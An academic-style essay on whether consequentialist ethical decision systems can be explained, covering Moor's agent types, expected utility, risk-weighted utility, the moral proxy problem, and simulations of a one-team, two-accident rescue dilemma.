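# Can automated ethical decision systems be explained? Technical choices with ethical weight in consequentialist procedures

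## Machine ethics, expected utility and the senses of explanation

Some computer systems make decisions that matter morally by predicting what each option could lead to, scoring the possible outcomes, and choosing the option with the best expected score. In *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI*, Clayton Peterson and Jan Broersen (2024) argue that there is a limit to how far anyone can explain these decisions, because the people who build such a system make technical choices that carry ethical weight, and nobody can explain those choices as decisions the system made.

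### Four kinds of ethical agent

Such systems belong to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build ethical considerations into the behaviour of machines. They often start from a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. His weakest category is the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethics built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance and then pays out the right amount without reasoning about honesty, because its engineers did that reasoning in advance.

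An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations, reasons with them, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). The standard example is an ordinary adult human.

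Moor thought that machine ethics should aim at explicit agents, since full agents may never exist in machine form and implicit ones are too modest a goal. But Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only one of degree. This matters for a program that maximises a score. There is certainly ethics in such a program, but a good deal of it may lie in the choice of score, much as the cash machine's honesty lies in its design.

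Moor expected that the more credible way to test an ethical machine would be to ask it for justifications and assess those, since people disagree about ethics and comparing a robot's verdicts with human verdicts will often settle little. His readers differ on which agents have to supply justifications, partly because "justify" can mean several things. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, read Moor's classification as requiring explicit agents to justify their choices. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, list the ability to justify a judgment under full agents, and add that humans are the only full agents so far.

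### Consequentialism as a calculation

Consequentialism is the view that the moral quality of an action depends only on its outcomes. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by well-being. A machine has to choose before the outcomes are in, so its designers need probabilities as well as values, and the usual way to combine the two is expected utility. For an option *a* with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ:

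EU(*a*) = p(o₁|*a*) × u(o₁) + p(o₂|*a*) × u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ|*a*) × u(oₙ)

Here p(o₁|*a*) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent takes option *a*, and u(o₁) is the value of that outcome. The procedure computes this sum for every option and selects the option with the highest total.

Suppose a doctor's surgery has one free appointment this afternoon and two callers, Ann and Ben, want it. A booking program scores outcomes in days of illness avoided. Ann probably has an ear infection. Seeing her today has a 90% chance of sparing her four days of illness and a 10% chance of making no difference. Ben's symptoms are most likely nothing, but there is a 20% chance that they are early signs of an illness that prompt treatment would shorten by twenty days.

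EU(see Ann) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

EU(see Ben) = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4.0

The program gives Ben the appointment, although there is a four in five chance that it will not help him. The program is risk neutral, meaning it selects by expected value alone, however widely the possible outcomes are spread.

People, however, are often cautious about the spread of outcomes. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory can accommodate this preference if each extra pound is worth less to the person than the one before. Suppose that utility is the square root of the sum won. Then the certain £100 has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 8.7. But this only works when each extra unit of the good really is worth less.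 If the designers hold that every day of illness counts the same, as the surgery's program does, then the theory leaves no room for caution about the spread of outcomes. Thoma points out that the usual way of designing artificial agents has this consequence, because it treats utility as a direct measure of how far the agent has achieved its goals. She adds that people who write about the subject do not often acknowledge this.

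### Why designers favour it

Peterson and Broersen connect the appeal of consequentialism to the common assumption that utilities and risks can be quantified. If they can, an ethical problem has the same form as any other optimisation problem, and computer science already has many tools for those.

The standard account of rationality in AI points the same way. In their textbook, which Thoma quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. In practice, a designer writes an objective function and then programs or trains the system to maximise its expected value. For a self-driving car, the function might reward arriving quickly, using little fuel and avoiding accidents, with weights for the trade-offs between them. A designer who wants an ethical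 system can add moral goods to the function and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that a robot with consequentialist ethics looks buildable, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one around duties or virtues.

The Bristol Robotics Lab's "ethical consequence engine", as Dennis and Fisher describe it, simulates the effects of a robot's available actions, including what nearby people and other robots will probably do. It scores each action on how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how close the robot gets to its goal. The robot then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these scores. The simulation also lets the robot detect harm from inaction, for instance when it could have stepped into the path of someone walking towards a hazard.

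Dennis and Fisher are themselves wary of the general approach. They think ethical reasoning nearly always has several objectives, and that well-being does not fit easily into a single function to maximise. Tolmeijer and colleagues list more specific difficulties. Somebody has to decide how far into the future to follow the consequences and how many people to include. Different measures of utility can recommend different actions. Even if the value of each consequence is correct, it may be wrong simply to add the values up. Outcomes may therefore be less quantifiable than they look.

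### What researchers built

Despite these attractions, consequentialist machines did not dominate the early literature. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for every published system, or design detailed enough to implement, whose main purpose was ethical behaviour. They found 49 papers from 1994 to 2018 and sorted them by ethical theory. The following counts are based on the entries in their classification.

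| Type of ethical theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological (follows rules or duties) | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Particularist (judges case by case, without general principles) | 2 |
| Hybrid (combines two or more types) | 12 |
| Configurable (leaves the theory to whoever deploys the system) | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper describes both a duty-based system and a consequentialist one. Eleven of the twelve hybrids have a consequentialist component, so 20 of the 50 entries score outcomes to some extent, but in six of those hybrids the rules dominate. Such a system would typically follow the rules and maximise utility only when they conflict. Nearly all the consequentialist systems apply the test to each action separately, as the surgery's program does, rather than to general rules of conduct. No system is based on virtue ethics alone.

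This count does not fit well with the idea that duties are much harder to program than outcomes, since rules were a popular choice in research prototypes. But the survey is a historical record of hand-built prototypes, not a guide to what organisations now use. More than half of the papers reported no evaluation or only an informal one. Classifying the papers by theory also took judgment. Two philosophers and a computer scientist did this, and after several rounds they still disagreed on four papers, which they labelled ambiguous.

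Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that nearly 35% of the machines explained their output. Their classification records whether a system explained itself fully, partly or not at all, but it does not distinguish between kinds of explanation, which are very different.

### Four things people mean by an explanation

Suppose that Ann rings the surgery to ask why Ben got the appointment. There are at least four answers she might be after.

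1. **A trace of the calculation.** Ben's expected benefit came to 4.0 days and Ann's to 3.6. The program can log every number that went into these totals, and anyone can check the arithmetic.
2. **The general rule.** The program gives a free slot to the caller with the largest expected saving in days of illness. This tells Ann more than the trace does, because it also covers cases that did not arise. With the other figures unchanged, she would have had the slot if the estimate of Ben's chance of serious illness had been below 18%.
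3. **The designers' reasons for the rule.** Perhaps the practice manager chose days of illness because the patient records already contained them, and rejected first come, first served because it favoured people who are free to phone at eight in the morning. These are facts about people. Ann would find them in the minutes of a meeting or in somebody's memory, and no log of the program's runs would contain them.
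4. **A moral justification.** This is an argument that the result, or the rule behind it, is morally acceptable. One might say that a day of illness is equally bad whoever suffers it, so the appointment should go where it can be expected to prevent the most. Ann might reply that the surgery has already turned her away twice this week, and that the program gives this no weight.

The trace, the rule and the designers' reasons are all explanations in the strict sense, since each helps account for the system's output. The moral argument has a different purpose, so it is clearer to reserve the word "justification" for it.

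Someone can have a complete explanation without a justification. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs accepted medical factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can see how the algorithm works, and that gives them a reason to reject it. Conversely, doctors have good grounds for giving paracetamol for pain, although nobody fully understands how the drug works.

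This rests on a distinction philosophers draw between motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a man called John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

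The designers' reasons in Ann's case are motivating reasons of this kind. The manager may have picked days of illness only for convenience, and the rule might still be defensible on grounds the manager never considered. Or the manager may have thought hard about fairness and got it wrong. Either way, knowing why the designers chose a rule does not settle whether they should have chosen it, although it may well show where to look for a mistake.

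Babic and colleagues conclude from this that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even when nobody can explain it. They mainly have in mind black boxes, such as large neural networks, that are too complex for anyone to follow. The surgery's program is easier to explain because its trace and its rule are open to inspection, at least if the probabilities do not themselves come from a black box. They remark that justifiability and explainability are both less of a concern for simple models like this. That seems too quick about justification, since the sports-car algorithm was also simple.

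The literature does not use these words consistently. Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, separates ethical justification, which gives normative reasons why a decision is good, from "propositional justification", which gives reasons why or how the decision occurred. He notes that writers on explainable AI commonly treat a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good. Dennis and Fisher say that the GenEth system can justify a choice by stating how two options compared and citing the principle it applied. In the terms used here, this justification is a trace together with a rule, and it leaves open whether the principle is a good one.

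Peterson also warns that when values conflict, every option sacrifices something, and reasonable people may disagree about which sacrifice to make. Even a sound ethical justification for giving Ben the appointment would therefore show only that the choice was defensible, and there might be an equally sound one for giving it to Ann.

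## A thought experiment about one rescue team and two accidents

A choice can have more than one defensible answer even when everybody agrees about what is at stake. Thoma illustrates this with an artificial rescue coordination centre that has one team and two fatal accidents. Sending the team to Accident 1 will save one person for certain. Sending it to Accident 2 gives a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma stipulates that the options do not differ in any other morally important way and that every life counts equally, so saving three people is exactly three times as good as saving one.

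A risk-neutral centre goes to Accident 2, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 there and 1 at Accident 1. Thoma suspects that many people would go to Accident 1, even with time to think it over, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The expected number at Accident 2 is then 1.02, so the risk-neutral centre still goes there, although it will save nobody about two times in three.

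This is an appeal to intuition, and the experimental evidence partly supports and partly undermines it. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one in three chance of saving 600. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same options in terms of deaths, a large majority preferred the gamble.

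Thoma's other case does concern deaths. A self-driving car on a dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside while a car carrying two people comes up from behind in the other lane. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the one person, or 0.003 expected deaths. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in the other car, or 0.002 expected deaths. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way. A risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in their lane to rule out killing two, and that this is also permissible.

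### Why decreasing marginal utility does not help

The centre's designers could try to make it more cautious by using decreasing marginal utility, which earlier made a guaranteed £100 preferable to a 50% chance of £300. They would define utility as the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving one life would then have a utility of 1 and saving three a utility of 1.73. A 50% chance of saving three would have an expected utility of 0.87, so the centre would choose the certain rescue.

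But the first person saved now adds 1 to the score and the third adds only 0.32. Someone can prefer the certain rescue without thinking that the third person matters less, since they may want to avoid a large chance of saving nobody. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion, meaning aversion to a spread in value itself. Decreasing marginal utility can't represent it if utility is supposed to measure value.

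She allows one way out, which is to treat utility, as many economists do, as whatever numbers represent a person's preferences. On that reading, the square root describes only how the centre chooses, not what lives are worth. Designers of artificial agents, however, do not usually read it that way. The system would also be hard to explain in practice, because a trace of the calculation would contain the figure 1.73 for three lives on either reading. It would not show whether the designers were being cautious or had discounted the third person's life.

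### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps value and caution apart. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst possible outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement on it. It multiplies each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. With outcomes ordered from worst to best:

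REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². Thoma does not work out what this agent would do in the rescue case, but it only takes a short sum:

REU(Accident 1) = 1

REU(Accident 2) = 0 + 0.5² × (3 − 0) = 0.75

So the cautious centre makes the certain rescue, while still counting every life as one. It would switch to Accident 2 only if the chance of saving three rose above about 58%, compared with about 33% for the risk-neutral centre. The score under r(p) = p² can be pictured as the average result of attempting an option twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. Two attempts at Accident 2 would both succeed a quarter of the time, which gives 0.75 lives.

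In a program, these two centres differ only in a single exponent, which is either 1 or 2. A designer who maximises expected value has set it to 1, even if nobody discussed the choice.

The lane-change case suggests that this exponent captures only one kind of caution. With r(p) = p², staying in lane scores −0.0060 and changing lanes scores −0.0040, so the cautious car changes lanes just as the risk-neutral one does. A different kind of caution favours staying. In a seminar talk on the same material, Thoma suggests that a cautious agent might look only at the worst possible outcome, or might give bad outcomes extra weight. Suppose a designer makes the score 99% expected value and 1% the value of the worst possible outcome. The verdicts (again worked out from Thoma's numbers, not taken from her) are as follows.

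| Rule | Rescue | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Gamble on saving three | Change lanes |
| Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² | Save one for certain | Change lanes |
| 99% expected value, 1% worst outcome | Gamble on saving three | Stay in lane |

Both cautious rules depart from risk neutrality, but in different cases, so a programmer told only to "make it a bit more careful" would not know which rule to implement.

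### The same choice many times

A human rescue coordinator may never face this decision twice, but the designer of a rescue system chooses a rule for every centre that uses it. Thoma therefore imagines someone who must make 100 of these decisions at once and choose the same option each time. She assumes the outcomes are independent, so success at one accident does not change the chances of success at another.

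Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The actual chance is about 0.04%, since the gamble would have to succeed 33 times or fewer. Over 100,000 lane decisions, always staying leads to 300 expected deaths and always changing to 200. Always changing has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250 deaths. Thoma argues that the safe options look unreasonably cautious when the decisions are considered together.

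In the 34% version, by contrast, a hundred gambles save 102 people on average, but there is still about a 46% chance that they save fewer than 100. Bringing that chance below 0.5% would take more than 30,000 repetitions. The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on the margin between the options.

The economist Paul Samuelson described the same pattern in 1963. He offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of 100 such bets. Going to Accident 2 is the same kind of bet, since it saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser cannot choose like this if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. Thoma (2019) explains why in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. Such a person would refuse the bet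 at all those levels only if extra dollars became almost worthless to him once he was a few thousand dollars richer, and then the large winnings from the series would hardly attract him.

Chew and Epstein (1987) point out in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles* that other theories allow the colleague's choices. Under Buchak's theory, for example, with r(p) = p², the colleague refuses one or two bets but accepts three or more. In the rescue case, three gambles decided together score 3.09, while three certain rescues score 3. The cautious agent's values and risk function stay the same, and only the number of decisions taken together changes.

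Some economists think the colleague was wrong to refuse the single bet. Ross (1999) reports that Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler attribute the refusal to "myopic loss aversion", an excessive sensitivity to short-term losses. This criticism is plausible for money, because most people with savings often take similar bets. It is less obviously right for a coordinator who will face one such rescue in a lifetime.

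### The moral proxy problem

So designers may get a different answer if they consider a hundred rescues instead of one. Whether they should consider one or a hundred depends on whom the system is deciding for. Thoma uses "moral proxy" to mean an artificial agent that decides on behalf of some human agent. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear who that human agent is. It could be a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car, the local authority that runs a rescue centre, or the kind of person the machine replaces. Or it could be a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the behaviour of many machines.

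People who write about ethical dilemmas for machines often assume the low-level answer without arguing for it. In a short piece for the London School of Economics, Thoma gives the example of the Moral Machine, a website that from 2016 to 2020 collected people's judgments about self-driving car crashes. Participants judged what one car should do in one crash, in scenarios that involved no uncertainty. Thoma expects that if researchers added uncertainty, the answers would be unlikely to be perfectly risk neutral.

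There are also positive arguments for the low-level view. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and a liberal might say that technology companies and governments shouldn't impose one attitude on everyone. Users are also closer to what happens, since they decide whether to deploy the machine and may have to live with the memory of seeing the harm. And if the law holds users responsible, it seems unfair to do so for choices that make sense only from a designer's position.

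Some authors already propose ethics settings that users can adjust. Thoma points out that, by the same reasoning, users should be able to adjust the treatment of risk too. Where that isn't possible, designers could adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, on the principle that one should be careful when choosing for someone else. Judging by the table above, a risk setting would probably need more than one adjustable value. Such a setting would also let users decide how much risk other people bear, since the people in danger in both of Thoma's cases are strangers.

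This weakens the complaint that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma acknowledges in the talk that stopping someone from endangering others is not normally paternalism. She thinks this may not settle the matter, because people have some leeway about risk even when others' lives are at stake. But a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the decision was the user's to make, which is the question in dispute.

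The main argument for the high-level view is that designers really are making the compound choice. To build cautious rescue centres, they would have to ignore that their rule will almost certainly save fewer people overall. Another argument is that chance largely determines which self-driving cars end up in dangerous situations, so it may be fairer to place responsibility with a larger group, or with the manufacturer, than with the unlucky owners.

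Both answers have drawbacks. On the low-level view, designers knowingly choose worse total outcomes, and regulators should not stop them. On the high-level view, companies or governments take control of decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to live with machines that may save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. A cautious user gets nothing in return for accepting a common rule, because in Thoma's cases the choices of other machines don't affect the odds that this user's machine faces. In traffic, by contrast, everyone can gain if all cars follow a coordinated driving style.

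The difficulty remains even if designers and users share the responsibility. Before negotiating a rule, they would have to agree whether they were negotiating about one rescue or a hundred. Thoma leaves the problem open and thinks the right answer may vary with context.

### Does repetition make risk neutrality compulsory?

If the repetition argument is strong enough, it might apply to users as well as designers. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma argues that it often does. Suppose that Samuelson's colleague is offered the bet on 100 consecutive days. If he considers it each morning as a single bet, he refuses every time and gives up an almost certain gain. If he chooses the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, he accepts every time. Since people face small risks all their lives, a resolute follower of Buchak's theory would treat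 small risks almost exactly as a risk-neutral person does. In the later chapter, Thoma still allows caution at the low level, arguing that dramatic rescues and near-crashes are rare for any one person and the stakes are high.

Zhao would not grant that exception. Each decision already belongs to a long series of different decisions, made by one person over a lifetime or by people collectively, so the argument applies even if the same decision never recurs. All but extraordinarily cautious people would prefer the series in which the option with the higher expected value is chosen every time. But Zhao admits that the simple version of the argument still needs a principle connecting what is best over a series with what someone ought to do today. It may also beg the question to tell risk-averse people that a bad result is very unlikely, since they are risk averse because they give bad results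 more weight than their probability warrants.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* shows that if one option has strictly higher expected value and the risk function is continuous, a follower of Buchak's theory will always prefer that option given enough independent repetitions. But no fixed number of repetitions is enough for everyone, because for any number, some risk attitude is cautious enough to still reject the option. Repetition also doesn't remove risk aversion between options with equal expected value. If Accident 2 offered a 50% chance of saving two, the centre with r(p) = p² would prefer the certain rescue however often the choice came up. Even someone who is only moderately cautious and has thousands of smaller decisions ahead can still depart from expected value in a single decision with very high stakes. Wilkinson reasonably adds that these may be the decisions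 that matter most.

For a designer whose system will make many similar decisions, the case for risk neutrality is still strong if the outcomes are independent, as Thoma stipulates. But real rescue centres running the same software would estimate probabilities in the same way, and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that the true chance of saving three is 30% everywhere or 70% everywhere. The average chance is 50%, so 100 gambles would still save 150 people on average, but the probability of saving fewer than 100 would be about 39%, not 0.04%. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, so that all 100 gambles succeeded or failed together, the choice would be between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody. This is the original problem with a hundred times as many lives at stake, so a designer who was cautious about the single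 rescue has at least as much reason to be cautious here.

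## Simulations of the rescue choice

The case for always gambling on Accident 2 depends on how many rescues there will be and how their outcomes are connected, so a program that relied on this argument would need figures for both. Clayton Peterson used simulations to see how much depends on such figures. In *Further Thoughts on Defining f(x) for Ethical Machines*, Peterson (2023) argues from the simulations that people who agree on consequentialism and rational choice theory can still reasonably disagree about technical issues with ethical consequences. Peterson and Broersen reuse part of that work in *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI* and add their claim about explanation.

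*Automated ethical decision, value-ladenness, and the moral prior problem* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024) describes simulations of this kind in detail and calls the difficulty the "moral prior problem". A moral prior is a belief or design choice that lies outside the decision procedure but determines its ethical output in advance.

The article opens with a science fiction story set in 2688. A dispatch program has one emergency vehicle and sends it to an accident involving three people, who all die. A scientist who discovered the cure for a deadly virus that day dies in her burning car. Sue, who supervises the program, finds that in 10,000 such choices it has never made the certain rescue, and she asks why. The program replies that optimisation requires risk neutrality in the long run, and that its simulations always favoured this policy. Sue therefore learns the general rule and that the program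 has tested it, but not what the tests assumed.

### The set-up

The simulated centre has Thoma's two options, but with *x* people at Accident 2 and a probability *pr* of saving them all. It faces the choice *n* times and takes the same option every time. In Thoma's repeated case, *x* is 3, *pr* is 0.5 and *n* is 100.

The article counts deaths as well as rescues, because in a dilemma something is lost whatever one does. Going to Accident 1 scores 1 − 3 = −2, since the three people at Accident 2 die. Going to Accident 2 scores 3 − 1 = 2 if the rescue works and −4 if it fails, which averages −1. Counting deaths can't change the ranking, although it looks like a different ethical position from counting only the people saved. Everyone the team doesn't save dies, so the score always equals twice the number saved minus the total number of people involved, which is the same for both options.

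For each combination of *x*, *pr* and *n*, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the benchmark, which is the total score from going to Accident 1 every time.
2. Simulate *n* attempts at Accident 2, each with probability *pr* of success, and add up the scores.
3. Do this 10,000 times and record the percentage of runs that end below the benchmark.
4. If the percentage is below 0.5%, always go to Accident 2.

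The article takes the 0.5% cut-off from Thoma and treats it as the point below which it would be irrational not to choose Accident 2 every time. But Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, uses the figure only to describe her example of a hundred rescues. Her general claim is that after enough repetitions the chance of doing better with the safe option becomes "very small", and she does not say how small it must be. Anyone who programs this argument therefore has to choose the threshold themselves, which is good evidence for Peterson's general point.

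A result above 0.5% doesn't show that the centre should go to Accident 1, either. Thoma thinks both options are permissible when the choice comes up once. A program that makes the certain rescue whenever the gamble fails the test therefore applies an extra rule that her argument doesn't support.

### The break-even probability

The two options save the same number of people on average when

*pr* × *x* = 1, so *pr* = 1/*x*

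With three people at Accident 2, the break-even probability is one in three. If the true chance of success is higher, enough repetitions will bring the share of worse runs below any cut-off, because the average number saved per attempt approaches *pr* × *x*. If the chance is lower, repetition weakens the case for Accident 2. With two people and a 50% chance, both options save the same number on average, and the gamble never passes the test, however long the sequence.

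The same reasoning works for any measure of utility. Let u₁ be the utility of going to Accident 1, u₂ the utility of succeeding at Accident 2 and d₂ the utility of failing there. The options are level when

*pr* × u₂ + (1 − *pr*) × d₂ = u₁

which gives

*pr* = (u₁ − d₂)/(u₂ − d₂)

The scores above are −2, 2 and −4, so the break-even probability is 2/6, or one in three again.

The article finds a counterintuitive moral principle in this formula: the more people there are to save, the less confident one needs to be of saving them. It argues that the principle holds however designers define utility, because u₂ − d₂ tends to grow with the number of people and so the fraction shrinks. This does not follow in general, since d₂ also appears in the numerator. Suppose a hospital can either give one patient a treatment that is certain to work, worth 1, or give *x* other patients a drug worth *x* if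 it works and −*x* if it is harmful. The break-even probability is then (1 + *x*)/(2*x*), which stays above 50% however many patients there are. The principle does hold for the rescue centre, because a failed attempt at Accident 2 always results in exactly one more death than the certain rescue would have, however many people are at Accident 2.

The principle also does not require risk neutrality. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the break-even probability for a single choice is 1/√*x*. This is 58% for three people, as before, 18% for thirty and about 3% for a thousand. A cautious centre requires better odds than a risk-neutral one, but it also accepts worse odds as the number of people rises.

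The article also concludes that the probability of success is irrelevant in the long run. This is too strong. The verdict depends entirely on whether the probability is above or below 1/*x*, and the gap between the two determines how long the long run has to be. A standard approximation for the number of repetitions needed to pass the 0.5% test is

*n* ≈ 6.6 × *pr*(1 − *pr*)/(*pr* − 1/*x*)²

This comes to about 60 repetitions for Thoma's original case and more than 33,000 for her version with a 34% chance of success. The number also depends on the cut-off. In the original case, it would be about 25 with a cut-off of 5% and about 100 with a cut-off of 0.05%.

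### A bus and an underground train

The article illustrates what the procedure can recommend with a case in which the people at Accident 2 are 30 passengers on a city bus, and a rescue attempt has a 5% chance of saving all of them. It uses Canadian road statistics, which show about 150,000 accidents with injuries a year from 2015 to 2019, to estimate how many times the choice would be repeated. If one in 2,000 of these accidents requires the program to make this choice, it will do so 75 times a year and 375 times in five years. If three countries use the program, the five-year total is 1,125.

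In this simulation, always going to the bus saved fewer people than always making the certain rescue in only 0.34% of runs. The program would therefore always choose the bus. On average, about 56 of the 1,125 attempts succeed and save nearly 1,700 people, while the certain rescues save 1,125. In the other 95% of attempts, everyone on the bus dies, and so does the one person the team could have saved.

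The second example is a Montreal underground train carrying 1,000 people, with a 1% chance of saving them all. Over 550 repetitions, an average of 0.39% of runs were worse than the benchmark, so the program would choose the train every time, even though that choice had a 99% chance of saving nobody.

This much repetition is implausible. The figure of 1,125 counts road accidents of every kind, but the simulation treats each one as a crash involving a full bus. A dispatcher is even less likely to face 550 train disasters that each compete with a smaller accident for the only team. With just 100 repetitions, always choosing Accident 2 does worse about 26% of the time for the bus and 37% for the train, so neither case would pass the test.

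The examples still challenge risk neutrality, though, because a risk-neutral centre would go to the bus even if it faced the choice only once. 5% of 30 is 1.5 expected lives, exactly as in Thoma's original case, and the train offers 10. Anyone who finds these verdicts unacceptable can object to them as single choices.

The article compares them with Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the idea that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The comparison is loose because each passenger on the bus has as much to lose as the person at Accident 1, and the small chance of saving any passenger seems to be the troubling part.

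### Computing the answer exactly

The article's reason for using simulation is that the exact distribution is intractable. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so *n* attempts have 2ⁿ possible sequences. For 100 attempts that is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to list.

But it doesn't have to. Every success saves the same number of people, so the order of successes and failures makes no difference. A hundred attempts can have only 101 different totals, from no successes to 100. If *k* attempts succeed, the policy saves *kx* people, and it does worse than the certain rescues when *kx* is less than *n*. The share of worse runs is therefore the probability that the number of successes falls below *n*/*x*. The binomial formula gives the probability of each number of successes:

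P(*k* successes) = [*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *pr*ᵏ × (1 − *pr*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For the bus, the policy does worse if 37 or fewer of the 1,125 attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 0.35%. For the train, one success saves more people than 550 certain rescues, so the policy does worse only if every attempt fails, which has a probability of 0.99⁵⁵⁰, or 0.40%. Both figures agree with the simulations to within sampling error.

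The exact calculation also shows that the gamble can go from passing the test to failing it if a designer expects one more rescue, although a longer sequence is supposed to strengthen the case for gambling. In Thoma's original case, with 54 repetitions, going to Accident 2 every time does worse if fewer than 18 attempts succeed. The probability of this is 0.45%, so the gamble passes. With 55 repetitions, 18 successes are no longer enough, because they save only 54 people. The probability of doing worse rises to 0.72%, and the gamble fails.

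Simulation adds another source of arbitrariness. With 54 repetitions, about 45 of the 10,000 runs should be worse than the benchmark, and the gamble passes if fewer than 50 are. By chance, the count will reach 50 or more about one time in four. So the verdict may depend on how many runs the designers chose and on the seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. A designer can avoid both choices by using the binomial formula, even though they look like clear examples of moral priors, since they are technical, fall outside the ethical theory and can settle the output. The designer would still have to choose the cut-off, because a better method of calculation can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

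### What an expected utility maximiser would do

A program that simply maximises expected utility would not use the cut-off either. If one attempt at Accident 2 saves 1.5 people on average, then *n* attempts save 1.5*n* on average, compared with *n* for the certain rescues, so Accident 2 has the higher expected utility for any *n*. The program needs the number of people and the probability of success, but not how often the choice will come up.

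The simulated procedure rejects a policy if it is too likely to do worse than the safe alternative. A risk-neutral agent gives no weight to that likelihood in itself, so the procedure is not a pure expected utility maximiser, even though the article presents the simulations as a study of expected utility in the long run. With ten repetitions of Thoma's original case, for example, Accident 2 has an expected 15 lives saved, compared with 10 for the safe alternative. The procedure still rejects Accident 2, because it has a 17% chance of saving fewer than 10.

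This limits what the simulations show about consequentialist procedures, but they are still relevant because designers have to justify making their program risk neutral. If they appeal to repetition, as Thoma does on their behalf, they need some idea of how many rescues are enough and how sure they must be that the gambles will save more people. These correspond to the number of repetitions and the cut-off in the simulations, but here they are part of the justification for the rule, so someone who inspected the code would not find them.

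### How to program ignorance of the probability

Thoma stipulates that the chance of success at Accident 2 is 50%. *Automated ethical decision, value-ladenness, and the moral prior problem* relates this to the principle of indifference, under which someone with no evidence for one outcome over another should treat them as equally likely. But a dispatcher might instead think the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, and have no reason to favour any value. She could then apply the principle to the possible values of the probability instead of to success and failure.

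One version of the simulation drew a probability at random for each sequence and used it for every attempt in that sequence. With draws between 0 and 1, Accident 2 did not pass the test even for large values of *x* and *n*. With draws between 0.25 and 0.75, it passed from 15 repetitions onwards when there were 20 people to save. Draws between 0.4 and 0.6 gave results closer to those for a fixed 50%. The average probability was 50% in all three cases.

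These results also have an exact explanation. In a long sequence, the proportion of successes will be close to whatever probability the program drew, so the policy does worse when that probability is below 1/*x*. The share of worse runs settles at the fraction of the range that lies below 1/*x*:

- For draws between 0 and 1, the share is about 1/*x*. With three people at Accident 2 it stays near one in three, and it falls below 0.5% only when there are more than 200 people.
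- For draws between 0.25 and 0.75, the share with three people is one in six, so the gamble never passes. With more than four people, it passes if the sequence is long enough.
- For draws between 0.4 and 0.6, the whole range is above one in three, so the gamble with three people passes eventually.

Another version of the simulation draws a new probability for every attempt. The results are then the same as with a fixed 50%, whichever of the three ranges the program uses, because the uncertainty averages out within each attempt. For example, drawing a probability between 0 and 1 and using it once gives a 50% chance of success. If a range is not centred on 50%, the results match those for its midpoint, so draws between 0.25 and 1 are equivalent to a fixed probability of 62.5%.

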